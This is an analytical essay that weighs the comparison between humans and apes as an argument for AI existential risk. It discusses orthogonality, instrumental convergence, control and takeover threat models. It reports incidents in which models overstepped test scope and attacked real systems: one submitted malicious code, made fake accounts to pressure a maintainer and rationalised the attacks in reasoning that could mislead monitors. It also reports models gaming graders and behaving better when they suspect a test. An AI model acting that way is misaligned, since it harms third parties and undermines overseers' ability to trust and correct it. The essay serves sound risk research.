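Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that very powerful AI systems would probably come into serious conflict with humans, partly because people will build them to serve some humans at the expense of others. However, a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours might not destroy anybody.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that this is equally true of nation-states. States have long-term goals, favour their own citizens and often come into conflict with other people. Yet nobody would conclude from this alone that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. One would first want to know how, for instance which weapons the state had and what sort of people controlled them. Svarc adds that instrumental convergence doesn't specify how much power an agent would want. A father needs some money and influence to look after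 his children, but not an unlimited amount, and getting more can mean giving up other things he values.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point but answer that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can hurt the other, and humans might have no way to hurt a superintelligence. They also consider a period of thousands of years, over which they think states too might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. And AI systems could have reasons for conflict if people constantly replaced them with better models, took the products of their work and frustrated their goals. Their argument needs instrumental convergence only to lower the chance of a good outcome by a few percentage points, not to make destruction certain.

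Deterrence can't be the whole explanation, since some weak states are safe. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and remains independent. But its safety depends partly on treaties and on other countries that would object to an invasion, and a superintelligence without equals would face no such objections. Weak groups have fared worse when a much stronger group wanted the land they lived on. British colonists in Tasmania wanted grazing land for their sheep, and within about three decades of their arrival, violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred.

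### Whether indifference is enough

Defenders of the ape comparison can reply to Pinker and LeCun that indifference is enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it has no wish to dominate. Farmers who clear a gorilla's forest don't have to hate gorillas, and colonists who want pasture don't have to hate the people who live there. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

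A machine could harm humans without malice, but indifference alone wouldn't cause harm. A pocket calculator has no concern for gorillas and doesn't harm them. Farmers harmed gorillas because they wanted a lot of land and could get it where gorillas lived. For a machine to harm humans in the same way, it would need a goal that led it to keep seeking more of something, and humans would have to be using what it needed or standing in its way.

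For its goals to conflict with ours, a superintelligence would also have to care almost nothing about humans. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could collect energy throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. Even a slight concern for humans might be enough to make it do so. But a system with no concern for humans wouldn't give up even that much, and one that saw humans as a threat might not either.

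The ape comparison can't show whether a machine would meet these conditions. Someone who knew that humans were more intelligent than gorillas couldn't have predicted that humans would want the forest without also knowing that humans farm, eat meat and have growing families to feed. The corresponding facts about a superintelligence have to come from elsewhere, such as a more successful argument for instrumental convergence or experiments on what goals training gives AI systems.

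## Whether the argument uses two meanings of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis allows a very intelligent machine to have terrible goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis, and they also accept that a superintelligence would be out of human control. But they think nobody can use both claims in the same argument, because "intelligence" means something different in each. They reconstruct the standard argument roughly like this:

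1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

On their reading, the first premise is about general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to reflect on what is worth pursuing. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine something like a human but much cleverer. The second premise is only about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says he uses "intelligence" in roughly this second sense.

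If a word changes its meaning partway through an argument, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that crows have no dark feathers.

One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a machine with general intelligence has both. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might lead the machine to change its goals.

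### One meaning for both premises

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout. Müller and Cannon try both meanings and find that each makes one premise doubtful:

| Meaning | Any level can go with any goals | Superintelligence would be out of control |
|---|---|---|
| General | Doubtful, because the machine could reconsider its goals | True |
| Instrumental | True | Doubtful, because the machine might never look beyond its task |

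On the first reading, both premises are about general intelligence. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes they change them. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of time. A superintelligence should be at least as good as humans at this kind of reflection, so Müller and Cannon think defenders need substantial new arguments to show that it would keep a pointless goal.

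Suppose instead that both claims are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world outside the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess machine that starts to acquire more computing power because it realises this would improve its play. To do so, the machine would have to consider its wider situation as well as chess moves, which Müller and Cannon regard as a feature of general intelligence. They see no reason why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

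They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the comparison doesn't help them much, because a general can rethink a whole campaign without asking whether the war is just.

### The machine that wants to win at Go

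Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent version of the Go program AlphaGo that wants only to win. People who fear superintelligence expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't seem to expect it to think that world domination would make people suffer, that it should keep its promises, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why such a capable machine could have the first thoughts but not the second.

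The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that it could have all of them.

Häggström first argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is extremely good at winning a board game will consider anything that affects whether it wins, including bribery, electricity and what its opponent is thinking. It doesn't need a second kind of intelligence to do so. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal.

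*Philosophy of AI*, a later handbook chapter by Müller, similarly explains intelligence as the ability to pursue goals flexibly. A fly keeps bumping into a glass door, a chimpanzee might realise that a stone would break it, and a human might find the key. The human understands the situation best, but all three want to get past the glass.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives a theoretical example of broad intelligence with a fixed goal, an agent called AIXI. AIXI could pursue almost any goal in a huge range of environments, but has no way to revise its goal. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power, so the example shows that broad intelligence with a fixed goal is coherent, but not that anyone will produce it.

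The second step is to distinguish considering a claim from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't believe that it is. Häggström thinks the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility" is similar. If "utility" means winning at Go, the claim is false, and the machine is intelligent enough to reject it. If the claim means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree but still has no reason to care, because its goal is to win at Go.

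The late version of o3 behaved a little like this when it broke its promise despite knowing that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The example shows that a system can take a consideration into account without acting on it, although what a company's leaders want isn't the same as what is right.

Finally, Häggström argues that an agent would judge a new goal by its present one. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Protecting ecosystems would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its present goal. Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives the example of someone who wants their football team to win. They have a reason not to change this goal, because they might then help the other side beat their old team.

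There are exceptions in which an AI has reason to change its goal, such as when others refuse to trade with a paperclip maximiser. In Häggström's own example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts a different goal, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees only because this would result in more paperclips.

This third step works best for a machine with one goal that it understands perfectly. Häggström thinks humans change their goals partly because they don't know what, if anything, they ultimately want. Today's language models may be more like humans in this respect than like the paperclip maximiser, since nobody writes a single final goal into them. If so, reflection might change their goals, for better or worse. Häggström accepts that we don't know how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and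 that this may depend on its design.

### If there are moral facts

So far, Häggström's reply assumes that no moral truth would move every intelligent agent. He says that most of his reasoning would fail if all of the following were true:

- Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. This is moral realism.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what is right will do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.

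Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The philosopher John Danaher had described a similar objection in a 2014 blog post, *Bostrom on superintelligence 1*. The objection is that if some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence can't have just any goal.

Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but concedes that he can't rule it out. He also concedes that one of his arguments is slightly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that protecting ecosystems is more worthwhile. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal was never just to make paperclips. This answer assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which the Tall Order would deny.

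He concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order is true, in which case a superintelligence would be harmless. If it is false, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%.

A superintelligence that did what was objectively right might also be harmful. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that produces it more efficiently. He suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the machine could use the other galaxies to produce pleasure.

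Müller and Cannon think defenders could instead save the argument by denying that anyone can judge one goal to be better than another. But then someone who warned about extinction could only mean that it was bad by their own standards, and couldn't discuss it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is sceptical of moral realism but debates ethics almost every day.

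### Knowing what is right without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung goes further than Häggström and argues that moral realism and internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe even if both were true.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

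Internalists also disagree about how strong the motivation has to be. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that sincere moral judgement is necessarily linked to "at least a minimal motivation". People who judge that stealing is wrong may still steal if they want the money badly enough. Similarly, a machine could have some motivation to spare humans and a much stronger one to make paperclips.

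Dung's main objection concerns amoralists, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but has no wish to behave well. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but say that the professor is only using moral words, not making real moral judgements. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

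Another possibility is that intelligence and good values tend to develop together. Dung considers the observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used to suggest a connection. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, and because two Nobel Prize winners in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

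The philosopher Peter Railton has a better argument for a connection between intelligence and morality. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so it would be hard to build a highly intelligent system that couldn't respond to moral considerations. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from wanting to act on it.

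Dung argues that a system's goals and abilities can vary independently, since developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system good at earning almost any reward. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. But a boat-racing program needs few abilities, and Dung leaves open whether every reward could teach a system to do almost everything humans do. If only some rewards could, developers would have fewer dangerous goals to worry about, but the remaining goals could still be dangerous.

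### Müller's later comments

Müller, posting as VCM, answered critics in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong. He emphasised that he and Cannon don't deny that AI poses an existential risk, and only want to see a sound argument for it. They end the paper by saying that they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

He confirmed there that the first premise means a superintelligence would "definitely" be out of control, but conceded that the argument might not need this. It doesn't, because a risk only requires that people could lose control. He conceded less on the main point. He thought a machine would need fairly high general intelligence to threaten humanity's existence, and that this would enable it to reflect on its goals. He assumed the results of this reflection would be "not random", but results that aren't random can still be bad for humans. When asked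 how goals relate to one another, he admitted that he and Cannon had no theory of this, and therefore no theory of whether an agent has to keep some goals fixed to judge the others.

He also asked defenders to explain what instrumental intelligence would be in the machines people are building. This is reasonable, since Häggström's examples rely on a machine whose goal everyone knows in advance.

Häggström thanks Müller for comments on his draft. But in the slides for a talk four months after the date on the draft, *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition*, Müller (2022) repeated the original dilemma without answering Häggström's reply. He added that current AI has only "as-if" goals, because a real goal must have subjective value for the agent and the agent must be aware of it. This distinction might matter for whether a machine deserves blame, but a chess computer with an as-if goal still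 beats people who really want to win.

Some of the dispute is about which abilities should count as intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes including the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing, and imagines AI that could disagree with its designers about their goals. On that definition, a paperclip maximiser might not be very intelligent, but it could be just as dangerous, because the definition doesn't affect what it can do.

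### Moral reflection and the apes

The short form of the ape comparison doesn't include the orthogonality thesis. "Intelligence" can mean general intelligence in both the explanation premise and the transfer premise, so the word doesn't have to change meaning between them.

Müller and Cannon could still argue that a machine with general intelligence would think about how to treat humans and decide to treat them well. But humans have general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on right and wrong, and they still shot gorillas, cleared their forests and infected chimpanzees with diseases in medical experiments. This mainly supports the people who fear superintelligence, because it shows that the ability to reflect on one's goals doesn't guarantee good treatment of less intelligent beings. The stronger side may never think about how to treat them, may reach the wrong conclusion or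 may ignore the right one.

Reflection can even make harm easier to justify. Müller and Cannon cite Immanuel Kant for the view that greater rationality brings better moral insight and motivation. But Kant, a great moral philosopher, thought that people have no direct duties to animals, because only beings who can reason as people do have moral claims of their own. He opposed cruelty to animals mostly because it makes people crueller to one another. A superintelligence might similarly conclude that humans don't reason well enough to have moral claims of their own.

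Müller and Cannon's view also has some support in how humans have treated apes. Moral concern is one reason people protect gorillas, and one reason the US National Institutes of Health ended its support for biomedical research on chimpanzees in 2015. A superintelligence might reflect better than humans do, and sooner. Also, most people who harm apes don't study ethics, whereas a single machine would both reflect and act. Still, individual people often do things they believe are wrong, such as buying meat from farms whose methods they condemn.

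In the 2022 slides, Müller suggests that the ability to reflect on goals is part of what makes humans so successful. If so, a machine without it might never gain the kind of power humans have over apes, and a machine with it might become moral. The first of these is possible, since people who can recognise a bad goal waste less effort on it. But humans gained power over gorillas with guns, roads and farms, which they could use without reflecting well on how to treat gorillas.

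However, the way humans treat other apes can't show that the orthogonality thesis is true of general intelligence. Nearly all humans care about food, safety, family and what other people think of them, and they have harmed apes in pursuit of these ordinary goals. Human behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether a generally intelligent machine could care only about paperclips.

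## Whether designing the machines changes the comparison

Carlsmith thinks the most important weakness of the ape comparison is that people have some say in what the AI systems they build care about. Chimpanzees "did nothing to intentionally steer" human evolution, whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces a more intelligent machine. But Carlsmith leaves open whether this control will be enough to get the results people want.

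Being the designer also has a disadvantage. Chimpanzees did nothing to make humans kind or clever, whereas AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year making their systems more capable.

### What developers can choose

Developers influence a system mainly by choosing what it learns from, what they reward, what it has access to, and when they train and release it:

| | What developers decide | Why this falls short of control |
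|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts and tasks the system learns from | Nobody can read it all, and the system may draw lessons from it that nobody expected |
| Goals | Which behaviour earns a reward | Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, as with the version of o3 that sided with its grader |
| Access | Which tools, accounts and networks the system can use | People hand over access because it is useful, or by mistake |
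| Timing | When to train, test and release | A rival may go ahead anyway, and tests may miss a dangerous ability |

People have already made mistakes about what AI systems can access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

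### Steering without full control

Carlsmith finds the comparison between training and evolution somewhat sobering. For millions of years, evolution favoured traits that led our ancestors to have more descendants, yet few people want as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex and company, which used to result in children. Once people had contraception, many chose to have few children or none. Training could similarly give a machine desires that produce high scores during training but different results once it has new options.

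Unlike evolution, developers have intentions, so animal breeding may be a closer comparison to AI development. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, letting only the tamest reproduce. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering and wagging their tails like dogs. Some also had floppy ears or patchy coats, which Belyaev hadn't selected for, though other researchers think the original foxes already carried these traits.

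Belyaev got roughly the tame foxes he wanted without understanding how their brains worked. But the foxes didn't know he was selecting for tameness. A fox clever enough to act tame whenever someone tested it would also have passed, and he might have ended up breeding for cunning instead.

A system can also do what people want nearly all the time without being under their control. RohanS (*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, 2026) is about 90% confident that today's AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, RohanS thinks there is about an 80% chance that early superintelligences will too. Yet RohanS thinks the existential risk from misalignment would be above 10% even if people only ever built systems like this, because of what those systems would do on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, and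 thought that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale goals nobody intended.

If a system misbehaves in one task out of ten million but does a billion tasks a day, it misbehaves 100 times a day. Most of these failures might be no worse than a rude email. The failures would be much more dangerous if they tended to happen when the system had an unusual opportunity to gain power.

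In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about today's systems would also be true of human slaves. Enslaved people usually did what their owners intended because refusing was dangerous. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled, and by 1804 they had ended slavery there and founded Haiti. Slaveholders could infer very little from everyday obedience about what people would do when they saw a chance to be free.

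### A baby's hold on its mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has often said that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In August 2025, he called a baby's control over its mother "the only model we have" of this, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025). Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to try to stay alive and get more control, as instrumental convergence predicts. So he wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct instead of trying to dominate it.

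Hinton explains the baby's power over its mother mostly in biological terms. In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones affect how she responds, and that she cares about the baby. He wants AI to care more about people than about itself.

But a baby controls very little. It can wake its mother at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and who looks after it. Hinton has also used adults and children to illustrate the danger that a superintelligence could control people. According to TechCentral.ie, he suggested at the same conference that it could manage them as an adult manages a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets.

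Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". People who gave up the power to dismiss the machine might live very well in its care, but they would be disempowered and couldn't correct it if it cared for them in a way they hated.

TechCentral.ie objects that the idea is sexist, but the idea doesn't really depend on mothers, since fathers and adoptive parents also look after babies. Adoptive parents are the more encouraging example for AI because they usually aren't closely related to the child. Evolution favoured parental care because it helped parents' genes survive, but the resulting affection can extend to others.

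Hinton expects most machines with a maternal instinct to keep it because they wouldn't want people to die. Häggström's reasoning about paperclips supports this, since an agent that cares about people has a reason not to become one that doesn't. Creating the instinct in the first place would be much harder. Over millions of years of evolution, neglectful parents left fewer descendants, yet parents in many societies have abandoned newborns they couldn't feed. Developers would have far less time and would need to tell real care from a good imitation.

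### Voters, shareholders and pets

In other relationships, too, the side that knows less seems to have control. Voters choose governments that employ economists, generals and scientists, most of whom know far more about their subjects than the voters do. In 1951 President Harry Truman, who had no college degree, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had graduated first in his class at West Point. MacArthur was famous and popular, and commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, but he obeyed the order and returned to the United States.

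Truman could remove MacArthur without being the better general, mainly because of the law. The Constitution made Truman commander-in-chief, and other officers would have obeyed him if MacArthur had refused to go. Shared interests helped, because MacArthur wanted to live in the United States and wanted it to win. Experts also disagree with one another, so voters who distrust one economist can listen to another.

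Shareholders have less success with managers. They can vote to replace a company's directors, and they often pay managers partly in shares so that both sides gain when the company does well. But the managers of the energy company Enron made it look profitable by hiding its debts. Its shares fell from about $90 in August 2000 to less than a dollar by the end of November 2001. Paying the managers in shares had given them a reason to raise the share price, whether or not they ran the company well. Courts later sent several of them to prison, but this didn't get the shareholders' money back.

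Law can restrain generals and managers because the people who enforce it are about as capable as they are. Human judges and police would probably struggle to enforce laws against a superintelligence, though rival AI systems might be able to.

Affection doesn't need anyone to enforce it, so it might survive a much larger gap in intelligence. On the LessWrong page *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a commenter playing devil's advocate suggests that housecats are the closest example of anyone stably aligning a much more intelligent creature, largely by taking advantage of maternal instinct. Some evidence supports this. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues found that cats asking for food add a baby-like cry to their purr, and that people find this purr more urgent.

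Cats get fed, but their owners decide whether they breed and often when they die. American shelters killed about 600,000 cats and dogs in 2024. People have also bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe, even though the people who buy them usually love them. So affection gives many pets a comfortable life, but it doesn't give them control or always protect them from harm.

Pets are less relevant to AI because humans bred animals less intelligent than themselves, but would be designing machines more intelligent than themselves. The nearest human example may be parents whose child grows up to be cleverer than they are. The parents can have a lasting effect on what the child values, but once the child is an adult, they usually have to rely on persuasion.

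### Chances to stop

Even if nobody can guarantee what a machine will want, people might have many chances to stop before it became dangerous. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints for intervention argument and reconstruct it from several critics' remarks. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity until the whole economy ran without human workers, because it would depend on people for energy and chips. They also think people should stop any government that tries to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

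In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI was wiping them out and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints come too late. Once a superintelligence existed, it could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion, and hack into weapons systems. It could also back itself up in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would cause chaos. Carlsmith makes a related point by contrasting AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from doing so.

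This reply relies heavily on the transfer premise, which the ape comparison is supposed to support. By definition, a superintelligence would be excellent at planning and persuasion, but it wouldn't necessarily have money or access to an unguarded data centre. The reply also treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single event. If AI improves gradually, people may first encounter a system clever enough to attempt a takeover but not to succeed, and they could learn a lot from its failure.

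Swoboda and colleagues find it more promising to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either. New models sometimes have abilities that nobody predicted, and developers understand little of how their models work. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading companies joined.

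Evidence from 2026 supports their doubts about whether people can tell when they have passed a checkpoint, and a checkpoint is of little use if people can't. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the risk from AI that does AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold.

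Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely more capable AI systems are to resist human control or take over completely. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

The evidence on cooperation is a little better than it was in 2023. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said that, after a series of incidents, they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. Some researchers and industry leaders now think the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development in general. But two companies slowing part of their own training is much less than an agreement that binds everyone.

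The argument concludes that humans have the ability to prevent a catastrophe, but they could have that ability and still be unlikely to use it. Scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. But cloning people wouldn't make anyone much money. People have had decades to stop burning coal, yet they burned a record amount in 2024 because it is a cheap source of power. AI is more like coal, because stopping would mean giving up something many people find useful.

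### How well steering worked in 2026

During a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

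The institute's investigators then recreated the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16. When the notes also said not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials. An instruction in the model's notes may carry less weight than one from a user, but the investigators still found this result concerning.

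Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue. If so, people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning could miss bad behaviour, because the reasoning makes the behaviour look acceptable.

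Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The mismatch between their answers and their actions was clear in only three of them when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but this may be partly because it was more likely to suspect it was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of being tested.

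The investigation gives some support to the view that design makes the ape comparison misleading. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 trials, and at least one newer model did better. The investigators could also return to the moment before the attack, change what the model knew and see what it did next, which no chimpanzee has been able to do with a human.

Anthropic's search for other incidents is also somewhat reassuring. It covered about 481 million transcripts, excluding the institute's test, and found the four earlier break-ins but nothing else as serious. However, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those transcripts, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

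People still worried by the ape comparison can point out that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm and attack anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. If so, asking a superintelligence about its intentions wouldn't be a good way to predict what it would do. Any improvement that occurs because a model suspects it is being tested could also disappear once the model is sure it isn't.

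Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Hubinger would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection more than what a typical human would want, but is still very worried about future models.

METR's second review gives a reason for this combination of views. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its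 methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

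Hinton has compared AI to a cute tiger cub, which people should worry about unless they are very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Today's models are safer because their capabilities are limited, but a superintelligence would not have those limits. Optimists can reply that a cub is easier to train than a tiger, and that developers can learn from their mistakes while the mistakes are still small. Developers may not have long to do so. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

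## How strong a conclusion the argument supports by itself

METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, yet it thought the evidence was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. These views are compatible, because it takes much less evidence to show that a danger deserves attention than to show how likely it is. People who compare humans with other apes draw conclusions of very different strengths:

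| Conclusion about superintelligence | What the ape comparison provides | What people have to add |
|---|---|---|
| It deserves investigation and precautions | A real case in which one species came to decide what happens to others, though nobody planned it | Reasons to think that people could build a superintelligence and that the precautions would be worth their cost |
| It has a substantial probability of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps 5% or more | Some reason to think that a far more intelligent machine could gain power over humans | Estimates of how likely people are to build one, what it would want, and how well people could restrain it |
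| It is nearly certain to cause one | Hardly anything more | Strong evidence that the machine would have deadly goals and that nobody could correct or stop it in time |

Carlsmith calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He uses it to help argue that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire" and requires extreme caution. But he bases his estimate of the chance of catastrophe on a longer argument, not on what happened to chimpanzees.

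Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2022 about an argument that already included premises about goals. She guessed that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that earlier work had dealt with some of her objections and that a slightly different version of the argument avoids the others. They also think current alignment methods would probably not prevent a catastrophe, which is a claim about engineering that the comparison with apes can't support.

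### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways nobody intended. The systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they could do with more power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

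| Premise | Probability | Support from the ape comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost by 2070 | 65% | Slight: species differ greatly in intelligence, but this doesn't show what people can build, or when |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | None |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | None: apes didn't design humans |
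| Some systems in use will seek power on a large scale, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Slight: humans took what they wanted from apes, but machines may want other things |
| This will go on until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | The most: apes have been unable to stop humans |
| Their disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Some: apes have done badly under human power, though they still exist |

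Multiplying the six numbers gives the probability that all the premises are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, but warned against putting much weight on the result. Lower or higher estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith described being "substantially more worried about classic existential risk from misalignment" than the typical person at Anthropic.

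If the ape comparison proved the premise about disempowerment outright, raising its probability in the 2021 figures from 40% to 100%, the total probability of a catastrophe by 2070 would rise from 5% to about 13%. Someone could therefore accept everything the comparison implies about power and still think a catastrophe by then was unlikely, because most of the remaining doubt is about incentives, engineering and goals.

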